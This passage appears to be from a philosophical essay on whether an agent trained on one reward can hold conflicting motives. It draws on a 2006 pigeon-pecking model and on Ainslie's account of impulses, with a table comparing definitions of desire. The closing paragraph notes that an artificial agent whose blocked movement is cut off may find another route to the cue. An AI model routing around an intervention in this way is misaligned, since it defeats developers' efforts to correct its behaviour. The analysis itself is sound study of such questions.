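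### Agents trained on one reward

An agent trained on a single reward can be in motivational conflict even if it has only one thing to want, because that reward signal can produce opposing influences on action, as it does in the 2006 model. The modellers built in the pull towards pecking, so the model shows only that such a conflict is possible.

Whether the second pull is a motive depends on what counts as a desire.

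| What counts as a desire | Does the pigeon have a second desire? |
|---|---|
| Representing something as a reward | No, if grain is its only reward |
| Pursuing an outcome through whatever actions bring it about | No, because it pecks even when pecking prevents the outcome |
| A state, triggered by a cue, that moves the animal to seek something | Yes, if it seeks the key as well as the grain |

Ainslie would probably accept a second motive only if something rewarded the pecking. Ainslie writes that "Impulses are clearly motives", but also holds that motives compete through the rewards they bring.

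The choice between these definitions affects what developers should expect when they intervene on an artificial agent. Blocking a movement should solve the problem if the cue triggers only that fixed movement, but if the cue makes the agent seek contact with it, the agent may find another way to reach the cue.
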